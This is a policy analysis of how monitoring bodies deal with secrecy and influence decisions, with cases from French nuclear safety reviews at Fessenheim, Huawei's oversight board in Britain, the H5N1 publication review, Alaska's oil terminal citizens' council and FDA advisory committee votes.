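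The Swiss way of writing documents is easier to copy. The authorities put secret material in annexes so that they can publish the main text in full. The public part of a safety report describes the protection in words, and a closed annex contains the calculations. The Swiss and Finnish authorities also explained publicly how they had assessed an aircraft crash, without giving the figures, while Germany kept an entire expert study of the subject confidential. Since countries facing much the same threat disclosed different amounts, some of the secrecy must have been a choice.

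Britain's nuclear security office published a guide to what it classifies and why. The French working group could not agree whether to recommend one. Some members feared a guide broad enough to cover every situation would extend secrecy, while others thought even such a guide would improve trust.

The United States and Britain both used a third party. The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, examined how the Department of Energy protected and stored material containing plutonium. In Britain, a parliamentary office used only public documents to write about terrorist attacks on nuclear sites. Its staff therefore had no duty of confidentiality, but they could not tell readers whether the secret assessments were sound.

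### The French High Committee

Four months after the EPR debate ended, the transparency law of June 2006 created a permanent national forum, the High Committee for Transparency and Information on Nuclear Safety (HCTISN), which began work in 2008. Prieur had objected to the bill because it did not make the committee an independent authority. The committee's funding and staffing partly support his objection. HCTISN's *Rapport annuel d’activité* for 2011 reports a state budget of 150,000 euros a year and a secretariat inside the environment ministry.

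The committee had about 40 members, including parliamentarians and representatives of local commissions, associations, operators, unions and state bodies. Sené and the head of the safety authority both sat on it. Greenpeace, which had walked out in 2005, had a substitute member.

By law, operators, the safety authority and other state services must give the committee any document useful for its work, a right the 2005 group did not have. But this right does not include a security clearance, and the committee publishes detailed minutes of its full meetings online. It can therefore press a company hard over commercial secrets, but defence secrets remain difficult to obtain.

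In March 2011, after several years of work, the committee adopted a report with recommendations on reconciling transparency with secrecy. It could propose measures, but the articles of the law that set out its powers did not require anyone to reply.

After the Fukushima accident that same month, ministers asked the committee to contribute to a safety review of France's nuclear installations. A working group of members examined the safety authority's draft terms for the review. The final terms covered the use of subcontractors and about fifteen installations other than power stations, as the members had proposed. Some members had also wanted the review to cover fuel transport and malicious acts. The committee noted that the timetable did not allow this at first. That may be true, since the timetable was very tight, but the question that had broken up the 2005 debate was postponed again.

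### Huawei in Britain

Huawei had been selling equipment to British telecoms networks since the mid-2000s, and British officials suspected that the company might be a threat. In 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers searched the equipment for weaknesses. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the engineers, who held British security clearances. In 2013 parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that the company was in effect policing itself, and the following year the government set up an oversight board.

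A senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Other members came from government departments and the network operators. The centre's engineers read Huawei's source code, the human-readable form of its software, and gave the board their findings, so its members did not need to read the code themselves. The board also received a yearly audit of whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. It then reported to the national security adviser and published a report that explained the main problems without giving attackers a list of weaknesses.

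The early reports were reassuring. But in 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had contained the risks to national security, partly because the engineers could read the source code but could not confirm that it matched the software running in British networks. In 2019 the board repeated the finding and said Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised the year before. Officials blamed poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. The reports were specific enough for outsiders to follow the reasoning, and they appeared even though Huawei had seats on the board.

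In January 2020 the government excluded Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent. This was consistent with the board's finding, since a cap makes sense for equipment that is badly made but under supervision. The government also acted because it considered Huawei a high-risk supplier, given the company's position under Chinese law.

In July 2020 the government went much further, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordering operators to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The board had made no new finding since January, but in May the United States had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Ministers argued that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that British experts could no longer be confident of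 managing the risk. The US government and many Conservative members of parliament had also been pressing for a ban. The board's work therefore probably influenced the January decision, but the July ban followed mainly from the US restrictions.

### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the work, consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could not forbid publication. The panel's members were mainly scientists and did not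 represent opposed interests, as members of a mixed body do, but it faced the same problem with secrecy.

The members read the full manuscripts. In December 2011 they unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would allow someone to repeat the experiments. The government passed on the recommendation and the journals held the papers back. But health officials watching for dangerous mutations needed those details, and nobody had a system for sending them only to the right people. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured eventually publishing the papers in full.

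The board met again at the end of March. Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers and made clear, among other things, that ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. Members also received a classified briefing. This time they voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The government accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

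The board had some good reasons to change its mind. The new information made the virus look less deadly, and without a secure channel, the only choice was between publishing everything and withholding details from people who needed them. But in a letter that reached the press, board member Michael Osterholm complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because they had not heard the briefing, though they could see from the vote that a third of the members still objected to publishing Fouchier's paper.

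The review also came very late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and by December editors, referees and colleagues had seen the papers. At the time of the board's second meeting, the government introduced a policy for identifying risky experiments before and during the research. A body that deals with dangerous knowledge needs to see research plans, because once a manuscript exists it can do little more than limit the number of readers.

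### When secrecy has emptied the body of effect

A body can respect every confidentiality agreement and go on meeting long after it has stopped mattering. Several signs are visible from outside:

- **Verdicts without reasons.** The Huawei reports named specific faults that outsiders could ask about. Readers who learn only that security is satisfactory have nothing to ask about.
- **Critics who leave, or stay only in name.** The French associations left openly. ACRO, the Normandy association from the Nord-Cotentin group, stayed in the EPR working group but described itself as a mere spectator, because the organisers called meetings at a day's notice and sent its volunteer a list of questions in the morning to approve by the evening.
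- **Subjects that drop off the agenda.** If a body never gets round to sabotage, its members may have stopped asking.
- **Refusals that no secret covers.** Exceptions such as defence and public safety accounted for only about 1 per cent of the cases before the French commission on access to documents. One public nuclear organisation simply did not send an independent expert its annual report.
- **Members who avoid public facts.** Someone who has read a secret file may keep quiet even about what the newspapers have printed, for fear of seeming to confirm it.

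The body can make these signs easier to spot by publishing figures on its access each year: how many documents it requested, how many it received, how long each took and which kind of secret the holder cited for each refusal. These figures will rarely reveal a secret. If the holder won't allow the body to publish them, the members have a good reason to resign and to say why.

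## Getting the findings into the decision

A monitoring body can read the right documents, agree on what they mean and still have no effect if its report arrives after the decision or goes to an official who doesn't have to answer it. Its founders can reduce this risk by settling in advance when the body reports, how early it can ask questions, who has to respond, and what it may publish if nobody does.

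A monitoring body has to report while the decision-maker can still change the plan, which is often well before the formal decision. By the time a minister signs a permit, engineers have usually settled the design and the company may have placed its orders. The body has to raise its questions even earlier, because an evaluation includes only the measurements planned for it. For example, engineers can inspect the inside of a reactor vessel only during a long shutdown. If a member of a local commission thinks of an extra check after the restart, EDF must either stop the reactor again, at great expense, or leave the question until the next review.

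A duty to respond is meant to stop officials from reading a recommendation and saying nothing. The monitoring body also needs the right to publish, because some officials will miss the deadline for responding.

### Three reviews at Fessenheim

For a ten-yearly safety review, EDF shuts the reactor down for several months, inspects it and makes the modifications recommended in earlier studies. Six months after the restart, it sends the regulator a report, and the regulator then takes a position on whether the reactor can keep running. The Fessenheim commission hired its own experts for all three rounds of reviews, which began in 1989, 1999 and 2009.

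*Rapport sur la visite décennale n°3 du réacteur 1* (Brom, Gary and colleagues, 2010), written by the experts for the third round, describes the earlier rounds. In 1989 the experts had too little time and struggled to get documents, though they believed their conclusions had led to extra checks. The second round went better. The departmental council and the regulator each paid half of the 40,000-euro fee, according to CLIS de Fessenheim. The experts had signed a confidentiality clause, but confidentiality came up again every time they requested a document, which caused delays.

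Many of the experts' questions about reactor 1 were still open when the review of reactor 2 began in 2000. The plant then promised answers within a year. According to slides from a seminar at IRSN (2016), it invited the experts to meetings with specialists from EDF, the reactor builder Framatome and the French Atomic Energy Commission. The meetings covered the ageing of the steel, the measurement of neutrons and the effects of earthquakes. The promise gave the experts access to people who had done the calculations, which is often more useful than a letter.

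For the third round the commission started earlier:

| Date | Step in the review of reactor 1 |
|---|---|
| September 2008 | The commission invites consultants to bid |
| 20 November 2008 | ASN's standing group of experts examines the studies common to all reactors of this type |
| March to June 2009 | The commission's experts hold three preparatory meetings with EDF |
| 17 October 2009 | EDF shuts the reactor down |
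| 24 March 2010 | The reactor restarts |
| June 2010 | The commission's experts report |
| 10 September 2010 | EDF sends ASN its final report |
| 4 July 2011 | ASN takes its position |

Although the experts reported a year before ASN's position, they came too late for the studies common to all reactors of this type, which ASN's own experts had examined four months before the first preparatory meeting. They also reported before EDF's file on whether reactor 1 was fit to continue operating, which was due in September 2010. They warned that their opinion would not be enough to inform the commission fully, and asked for EDF's file so that the commission's working group could study it.

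The experts had little time to study the material they did get. EDF's engineers had spent nearly ten years preparing the review, while the experts had six or seven meetings and a few site visits. In the first two rounds, the experts had found that they could miss an important problem if EDF didn't mention it, so they took many of their questions from ASN's inspection letters and IRSN's analyses.

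### What the experts asked and what changed

The most technical questions concerned the reactor vessel. Below a certain temperature, its steel can crack suddenly instead of stretching, and years of exposure to neutrons from the fuel raise that threshold. EDF keeps samples of the same steel inside the reactor and removes some from time to time for testing. Tests on samples removed in 2005 implied that after 40 years of operation this threshold would be 27°C for one of the rings that make up the vessel and 63°C for the weld. EDF's cautious formula had predicted 58°C and 85°C.

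The lower figures were good news, but EDF had not told the experts how uncertain the figures were. The experts put the uncertainty at about 30°C or more in either direction, which is roughly the difference between the measured value for the ring and the value given by the formula. They also asked EDF to state how many more neutrons the vessel could absorb rather than how many more years it could run, because the number of years depends on how EDF operates the reactor.

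The experts objected to EDF's sampling plan for the containment building. Pipes and cables pass through the building's steel lining at 167 points, and EDF planned to examine the welds at about a quarter of these on one reactor per site. It found nothing wrong at Fessenheim and concluded that it did not need to extend the checks to its other reactors. The experts disagreed, and asked why EDF had not picked the same quarter at every site.

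The experts also asked for the yearly inventories of radioactive waste produced, removed or stored at Fessenheim since the previous review. EDF had not supplied them by June 2010, so the experts used the national waste agency's inventory and told the commission to keep asking EDF.

The clearest outcome concerned the basemat, the concrete slab under the reactor. In a severe accident, molten fuel could burn through the vessel and then through the slab. The experts called this an important open question. In July 2011 ASN allowed the reactor to run for up to ten more years on conditions that included a stronger basemat by 30 June 2013. But the experts themselves said that IRSN had already asked for reinforcement, so ASN might well have required it without their input.

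The experts also wanted EDF to finish strengthening the turbine hall against earthquakes, because its collapse could damage the electrical building next to it. EDF had already begun this work because ASN and IRSN had asked for it. On the evidence available, EDF acted most on the experts' requests when an official body had made them too. When the experts reported, EDF had not met the requests that came mainly from them, which were for the waste inventories and wider checks on the containment.

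One finding came more from their own analysis, a review of more than 240 incidents. They found that reactor 1 had been close to the national average until about 2004, but had roughly twice as many incidents as the average over the next five years. They saw a decline in safety culture that could eventually weaken the plant's response to a crisis. They found nothing else alarming in the files.

In February 2011, five months before ASN took its position, one of the experts used the incident figures in a public reply to EDF. Brom (2011) reports 20 incidents for 2008, against an average of 11.3, and adds that EDF had not contradicted the finding at the commission's hearing. The public route worked as it should here, because the claim was specific and EDF had already had a chance to correct it. The figures are less conclusive than he suggests, since a plant that conscientiously reports small faults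 will also have a high count.

ASN set 40 requirements for reactor 1. According to ASN's *EDF nuclear power plant at Fessenheim*, EDF later proposed different technical solutions for three of them, and ASN reworded those three without changing the deadlines or safety objectives. ASN's *Third ten-yearly periodic safety review of Fessenheim NPP reactor n°2* (2013) also set out new requirements for the other reactor. A commission that stops work when the regulator announces its position will miss the later stage when the operator can still negotiate what a requirement means in practice.

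### Moving the questions forward

ASN used the Fessenheim review as a model for other commissions. ASN's *Guide de l'implication locale des CLI dans les 3èmes visites décennales* (2010) lets them choose between a briefing from the regulator, an expert study on one subject and a wide-ranging study like Fessenheim's. According to the guide, a wide-ranging study should start at least 18 months before the shutdown (Fessenheim's began about 13 months before) and a single-subject study at least six months before, so that the results are available before ASN takes its position.

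Under the guide, experts can ask EDF anything in writing, but EDF doesn't have to produce new documents for them. EDF, ASN and the commission can comment on the draft report and then meet the experts to discuss it. ASN pays half the cost if it has the money.

An early start at one plant doesn't help much with decisions that apply to a whole type of reactor. For the fourth reviews of the 900-megawatt reactors, the authorities opened the discussion earlier. IRSN's *Questions techniques de la société civile sur le 4ème réexamen des réacteurs* (2022) describes a dialogue between local commissions, associations, IRSN, ASN and EDF that had been running since 2014. According to ANCCLI, ASN and IRSN's *Dialogue technique sur le 4ème réexamen périodique des réacteurs 900 MWe* (2018), a new series of meetings began in 2018 to collect outsiders' questions while the official experts were still examining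 the files.

The fifth reviews went further. In October 2024, the commissions could discuss IRSN's analysis of what the review should cover while ASN was still consulting the public on that question. The programme is in ANCCLI and IRSN's *Orientations du 5ème réexamen des réacteurs de 900 MWe* (2024). This is probably the easiest time to influence a review, since adding a subject then takes only a sentence in the terms of reference, while adding it later may mean repeating years of study.

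Local commissions have two opportunities to raise questions about the 20 larger reactors, of 1,300 megawatts. ASNR's *Réacteurs nucléaires de 1300 MWe* explains that the public could comment in 2025 on the requirements common to all of them. A public inquiry then follows on each reactor's own report before ASNR sets further requirements for that reactor. Commissions can raise questions about the design in the 2025 consultation and questions about their own site in the inquiry.

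All this gives outsiders more chances to speak, but also more meetings to attend. A small commission may do better to follow one subject from the first consultation to the last inspection than to comment briefly on everything.

### A citizens' council for an oil terminal

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Hours earlier, a committee in Valdez had been discussing whether the industry could cope with a large spill. The oil had come through the Trans-Alaska pipeline to the Valdez terminal, which Alyeska operates for the oil companies that own the pipeline. Before the accident, people from Cordova, a nearby fishing town, had asked Alyeska to work with local citizens, and Alyeska had refused.

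*Community Involvement Versus Big Oil* (Devens, 2000) describes how Alyeska came to sign a contract after the refusal. John Devens was mayor of Valdez in 1989 and later became the citizens' council's executive director. Alyeska agreed to talk within about two months of the spill, while Congress was working on a new pollution law. Organisers from the affected towns and interest groups started meeting in July, founded the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council in December, and signed the contract in February 1990. The Oil Pollution Act followed in August. Devens doubts that Alyeska would have signed without the prospect of the act.

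The contract gives the council the same access to Alyeska's facilities as state and federal officials. According to the council, it also protects the council's independence and long-term funding. The amount of funding is less secure, because the two sides renegotiate it every three years. In return, the council monitors the terminal and the tankers, carries out research, and advises Alyeska and the public.

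The act requires one citizens' council for the sound and another for Cook Inlet, but it lets an existing group under contract to Alyeska take the place of the sound's council. Each year the Coast Guard, on the president's behalf, must certify that this group broadly represents the area's communities and interests and serves the purposes of the law. If the contract ended, Alyeska would have to fund a new council under the act. The yearly certification helps prevent one faction from capturing the council, but it also gives the Coast Guard some leverage over a body that monitors the Coast Guard's work.

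Under the act's standard arrangement, an association of industry and government representatives would have had to give a council written reasons within five days if it rejected or substantially changed a recommendation. The contract replaced that arrangement, so the council has had to rely on access, publicity and negotiation.

When Devens wrote, the council had 18 member organisations: two boroughs, seven cities, two villages, an association of villages on Kodiak, an Alaska Native corporation and five interest groups. Each chooses a representative for a renewable two-year term. Nine state and federal agencies attend without a vote. The oil companies have no seat, unlike the operators in the Nord-Cotentin group. The council therefore speaks for people with much to lose from a spill and has to reach any agreement with the industry outside its meetings.

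The council had 17 full-time staff and four technical committees, and could pay for its own studies. Devens thought it sometimes remembered the history of an issue better than the industry did, because board members can serve for many years while oil executives move on. That memory helps when a company quietly drops an old commitment. Attendance was a weakness. Board members worked 20 to 40 hours a week after the spill, but their energy declined, and the board never used its power to remove inactive member organisations.

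### What the council changed

The council's clearest success, though small, was getting new weather equipment for the sound. In 1991 it decided that the sound had too few weather stations for captains to judge the wind and sea before leaving the terminal. It lobbied for federal money, Congress provided $500,000 in 1994, and the equipment was in place by May 1995.

Its campaign on air pollution is harder to judge. Loading a tanker pushes out vapours that contain benzene, which causes cancer. The council recommended that Alyeska capture these vapours, but Alyeska replied that it would do so only if someone traced a health risk to the terminal or the law required it. In November 1993, nearly three years after the council began its work, Alyeska announced that it would install vapour controls.

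By then Alyeska and the council had agreed in principle to study together where the benzene in Valdez came from, and federal rules requiring controls were expected within a year. The rules did follow, so Alyeska would have had to install controls anyway, though the council may have led it to decide a little sooner. Alyeska put controls on only two of its four loading berths, and the council kept pressing for more.

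Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined both Alaskan councils that year. GAO's *Oil Spill Prevention* (1993) credits them with many positive changes and much more citizen involvement in monitoring terminals and tankers, and finds no serious problem in how they handled their money. But the auditors did not find the partnership between citizens, industry and government that Congress had wanted. The parties disagreed about how to design studies, who could review and release the results, and how far a council should campaign for change. Considerable mistrust remained between the councils and the industry, and the Environmental Protection Agency was not taking part in one of the councils.

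Some of that mistrust was probably unavoidable, because a council that monitors the industry closely will sometimes annoy it. Quarrels over releasing studies were more damaging, since they could delay a finding until it no longer mattered. In 1995 the council and Alyeska agreed on a protocol for handling disputes. Each promised not to surprise the other, and they set up a procedure similar to mediation. Devens says relations improved considerably, though some parties still left the council out at times.

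### Rival studies and a joint one

The council's longest technical dispute was about the tugs that escort loaded tankers out of the sound. These tugs must be able to control a tanker that loses its engine or steering. In a 1999 article, the political scientist George Busenberg compared two ways the council and the industry handled this question. At first they relied on rival technical analyses, and neither side accepted the other's. Later they jointly sponsored a risk assessment by a single research team, which all the parties supervised, and they accepted its results.

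The joint assessment began when the oil company BP invited the council to take part. The shipping companies, the Coast Guard, Alaska's environmental agency and Alyeska also participated. They worked for 18 months and, in their final report in December 1996, recommended eight measures, including changes to the escort system, better traffic management and ways to reduce human error. The industry then changed the escort system and brought in new vessels.

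To get its place, the council had to accept that only three board members and the executive director could take part, and that they would keep some of the companies' information from the rest of the council and the public. Residents criticised the council for accepting these terms. It decided that a place on these terms was better than none, and later insisted that the companies test the new arrangements to show that they reduced the risk.

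Busenberg's comparison suggests that a study is more likely to change a decision if the decision-maker helped to commission it. Alyeska's owners could dismiss the council's consultants as hired critics, and the council could dismiss the industry's consultants in the same way, but neither side could easily say that about a team it had helped to choose.

The two episodes differ in other ways, though. The joint study came after the 1995 protocol, when the parties already got on better, and BP may have invited the council because the company was ready to change the escorts. There was also some cooperation in the early years. In 1991 the council questioned the equipment for towing disabled tankers. It then drafted a study with industry and government and shared the cost with the shipping companies. According to Devens, that study led to changes in escort procedures and tighter performance requirements.

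Devens concludes more broadly that cooperation works better than confrontation in the press. He ran the council and had to renegotiate its funding, which gave him reasons to think so. Some volunteers wanted the council to take stronger positions, while some people in the industry thought it should do Alyeska's public relations. Much of the literature on the council's success comes from the council itself. The GAO audit is more independent, but it predates the joint assessment and can't show whether the escorts became safer.

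Congress intended the Alaskan councils as demonstrations and was to consider requiring others at crude oil terminals across the country, but by 2000 the United States had no other such council. The conditions in Alaska were unusual: a disaster that Americans had watched on television, a single terminal, a rich operator and a law about to pass. A region without these conditions would find it hard to get the same contract.

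### A board that the energy secretary must answer

Unlike the Alaskan council, the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is owed a response to its recommendations. Congress created it in 1988 to monitor the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, which the civil nuclear regulator did not oversee. The president appoints its members, up to five experts in nuclear safety, with the Senate's consent. It is not a mixed body, because neighbours, unions and contractors have no seats, but it shares a mixed body's main limitation, which is that it can investigate and recommend but the energy secretary decides.

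The law sets out what happens to a recommendation:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft for comment, and then publishes the final text.
2. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer. The board can allow more time.
3. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board can repeat or revise the recommendation. The secretary then takes a final decision and has to explain it publicly and to Congress.
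4. If the secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce a plan for carrying it out, and normally a year to finish. If it needs longer, it must tell Congress why.

If the board sees an imminent or severe threat, it also sends the recommendation to the president.

Secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations, at least in part, but the department has not always carried them out on time. In 1994 the board recommended that the department quickly make safe the plutonium and other materials left in tanks, pipes and containers when weapons production stopped. The department accepted and drew up a timetable, but fell behind, and in 2000 the board issued a second recommendation on the same problem. The duty to respond had not got the work done on time, but it had produced dates that the board could use to show the work was late.

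In May 2018 the department weakened the board without interfering with its recommendations. It issued Order 140.1, which governed how staff and contractors dealt with the board. The order allowed the department to withhold documents about decisions still under discussion, and narrowly defined which facilities and people the board was meant to protect. Workers on the sites, for example, did not count as part of the public. The board objected that it could not do its job under the order.

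Congress sided with the board and amended the law in December 2019. The amendment gave the board prompt and unfettered access to the facilities, staff and information the board considers necessary, and stated that its task includes the safety of workers. The department rewrote its order the following year. The board won these changes only because it had allies in Congress. Without such access, a secretary who controls what the board sees can answer every recommendation on time and still avoid awkward ones, because the board never learns enough to make them.

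### Better decisions or better refusals?

A sceptic would say that a duty to respond mainly produces well-written refusals. A minister who has already decided can have his staff draft the reasons, sign them and go ahead as planned. The French minister who refused to open the EPR files gave his reasons, but the critics still couldn't read the files.

A refusal that gives reasons can help a monitoring body decide what to do next. When Alyeska named the two conditions under which it would capture its vapours, the council learned that it could look for evidence of a health risk and support a federal rule. Written reasons also stay on record after the officials who gave them have left. If a ministry rejects a safety measure in 2026 because it costs too much and the price halves by 2030, the body can ask again and quote the ministry's own argument.

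The duty to defend a choice in public probably has the most effect where nobody has thought hard about the question. An official may find that he can't defend his choice, and it is then easier to accept a cheap improvement than to invent a reason against it.

The duty may also tempt a body to ask for less. If members count accepted recommendations as successes, they will learn to recommend what the decision-maker already planned to do. At Fessenheim, the experts' work on the basemat, an issue IRSN had already raised, would have counted as a success, and their work on the waste inventories, where outsiders needed to keep asking, as a failure.

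Nobody seems to have compared similar bodies with and without the duty. The American board also has a technical staff, inspectors at the main sites and the power to summon witnesses, any of which could explain why secretaries usually accept its advice. A duty to respond is cheap, however, and the bad outcomes seen so far come from its limits and not from any harm it did. A founder should therefore ask for one, and write it so that it is hard to satisfy with empty words:

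- Name the person who must answer. A reply from "the company" commits nobody.
- Require a separate answer to each recommendation, so that a welcome for the report as a whole can't hide a refusal.
- Set the deadline before the decision takes effect. Forty-five days is reasonable for a change to a nuclear site, but would be useless for a decision due next week.
- For each acceptance, ask for a date and a named official to carry it out. For each refusal, ask what evidence would change the answer.
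- If the deadline passes, let the body publish the recommendation with the words "no reply received" and send it to whoever oversees the decision-maker.

The last rule needs no new investigation and no vote, so members who would hesitate to attack the operator in the press can agree to it in advance.

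## Measuring whether the body changed the decision

When a decision-maker must accept or reject each recommendation, a monitoring body can count the acceptances. This count measures agreement, which can be high even if the body had little influence on the decisions. The decision-maker may have already planned to do what the body recommended, or the members may have recommended only what they expected the decision-maker to accept.

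A hypothetical body advises a ministry on 100 decisions, and the ministry follows the advice in 78. In 70 cases the ministry would have done the same without the advice, so those cases are not evidence of the body's influence. In the other 30 decisions, the ministry intended to do something other than what the body advised, and the advice changed its decision in 8 of them, or 27 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 70, which nobody can observe. If the true number is 75, the body changed 3 of 25 contested decisions, or 12 per cent. If it is 65, the body changed 13 of 35, or 37 per cent.

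Members can improve their score by holding back recommendations they expect the ministry to reject. If they had held back 15 of the 22 that the ministry did not follow, it would have followed 78 out of 85, or 92 per cent. The stricter measure would also have risen, from 27 per cent to 53 per cent (8 of 15), though the body would still have changed only eight decisions.

Anticipation biases the figure in the other direction. Suppose that in 10 of the 70 cases, officials had dropped a different plan before the body saw it, because they knew the members would object. An evaluator who compares the ministry's proposal with its final decision would see no change in these cases and conclude that the ministry would have decided the same way without the body. But without the body, only 60 decisions would have matched its view, so it changed 18 of the other 40, or 45 per cent. This bias grows as officials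 get better at predicting the body's objections.

### What each method can establish

Recommendation tracking is the cheapest method. The evaluator lists every recommendation with its date and records what the decision-maker did about it. This shows how often the decision-maker and the monitoring body agreed and how long action took, but it can't show why the decision-maker acted. It also reveals broken promises, such as the US Department of Energy's missed deadlines for making its plutonium safe.

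Comparing drafts from before and after the advice gives stronger evidence that the advice caused a change. For example, the final terms of the French safety review after Fukushima covered subcontractors, as members of the High Committee had proposed. But other people may have asked for the same thing. The most convincing change is one that only the body requested, so the evaluator has to collect everyone's comments. This method also misses anything officials changed before they wrote the first draft.

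Evaluators can establish why a decision was made by following a recommendation through memos and minutes and asking the people involved what they would have done without it. A note written at the time, in which an official says he is changing the plan because of the advice, is stronger evidence than a recollection ten years later. Members of the body tend to credit themselves, while officials may praise it out of politeness or play down its role to protect their own authority. Complete files that never mention the advice are evidence against influence. Britain's decisions on Huawei need this kind of tracing because the American chip restrictions came between the oversight board's findings and the ban.

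Some decision-makers have to publish such files. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, must release its scientific reviews thirty days after approving a new type of drug, according to *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). An evaluator can read these reviews to see whether the agency's staff disagreed before the decision.

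The best way to detect anticipation is to compare similar sites or decisions that had no such body, because this shows what officials do when they expect no questions. Fair matches are hard to find. Most American oil terminals have no citizens' council like the one in Prince William Sound, but they also haven't had a spill like that of the *Exxon Valdez*, which could itself have changed officials' decisions. Almost every civil nuclear site in France has a commission, so an evaluator there would have to compare how much each commission did. If, after a ten-yearly review, the regulator set more site-specific requirements where the commission had paid for a study, that would suggest influence but not prove it, because a plant with more problems is more likely to prompt both a study and extra requirements.

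### Votes on new drugs

Some of the best data on how advice relates to decisions come from the FDA's advisory committees. These panels of outside experts, along with some patient, consumer and industry representatives, meet in public and usually vote. The agency is free to ignore the vote.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the advice in 22 per cent of cases, and in three-quarters of these it was more restrictive than the committee. Disagreement was more likely when the committee itself was divided. Media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference. The agency agreed with its committees 78 per cent of the time, as in the invented example, but the study did not estimate the FDA's equivalent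 of the 70 in that example.

A later study covered only prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found agreement in 262 of 298 votes, or 88 per cent. Their figures for new drugs also show how much depends on when the evaluator stops counting:

| Outcome for new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
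|---|---|---|
| FDA approved after a favourable vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| FDA withheld approval after an unfavourable vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 | 5 of 25 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was more lenient | 8 of 30 | 20 of 25 |

(The right-hand column leaves out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced.)

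The FDA looks stricter than its advisers when its decisions are counted one year after the vote, but more lenient when they are counted up to 2022. By then, slow approvals had come through, and the FDA had approved some drugs that a committee had voted against, possibly on new evidence. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. An approval two years later, on better data, does not overrule the committee. If the vote led the FDA to ask for those data, the vote succeeded, although the tracking study records it as a failure.

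Daval and colleagues give three possible reasons for the high agreement, and the counts are compatible with all of them: the committees persuade the agency, committee members predict what the agency will do, or the agency arranges the committee to favour the decision it wants.

The FDA also chooses which questions to put to a committee. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, while its rate of agreement with the committees stayed fairly steady. If an agency follows the same share of its advisers' recommendations but consults them about a third as often, they have probably lost influence, and the agreement rate does not measure that loss.

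The most contested case is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm. In November 2020 the committee voted almost unanimously against it. Members felt it did little to treat the disease, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021 because it reduced deposits of a protein in the brain, which the agency thought was reasonably likely to help patients. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on whether to approve the drug on that basis.

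A tracking study counts aducanumab as one disagreement among hundreds. But Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer, Biogen, discontinued the drug in 2024. Medicare reviewed the evidence for itself, so the committee's vote may have contributed little. Still, an evaluator who looks only at the agency that received the advice would miss any effect the advice had on other organizations.

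The FDA's use of committees has become less predictable since then. In September 2025 its head of drugs, George Tidmarsh, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs. KFF Health News counted seven committee meetings since President Trump's return to office, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms* reports that Tidmarsh then denied saying the FDA would abandon the panels. In July 2026 a committee voted on two individual products in two days, according to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

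One of these was RP1, a melanoma drug made by Replimune. The FDA had rejected it twice, and just before the meeting its reviewers called the company's submission "not interpretable". The committee voted 10 to 3 in favour, and in August the agency approved the drug, according to BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability*. The FDA's commissioner and the official who oversaw many of its most disputed decisions had both left that spring. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* reports that their successors had already reversed several of their positions on other companies' drugs. The new leaders might have approved RP1 without a vote, so a simple before-and-after comparison could give the committee too much credit.

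Evaluators have a written baseline from another July meeting. Mondaq's *Compounded Peptides On The Loose* (2026) reports that FDA staff advised against letting pharmacies prepare medicines from any of seven peptides, and that a committee then backed six of them, three by 8 votes to 6 with one abstention. If the agency now allows the six, evaluators can use the staff's advice to show that its scientists had not already settled on that outcome, but not to establish what their superiors had intended.

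### The transportation board's record

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and issues recommendations that nobody has to carry out. It records the response to each one and decides whether that response is acceptable, so it marks the answers to its own advice. Its success rate varies enormously with the method of counting:

| What is counted | Acceptable outcomes | Share |
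|---|---|---|
| Recommendations closed in 2025, annual report | 113 of 125 | 90% |
| Recommendations closed in 2025, website | 67 of 76 | 88% |
| Closed in 2025, federal transport agencies and Coast Guard only | 36 of 43 | 84% |
| The same agencies, plus open recommendations with an unacceptable response | 36 of 240 | 15% |

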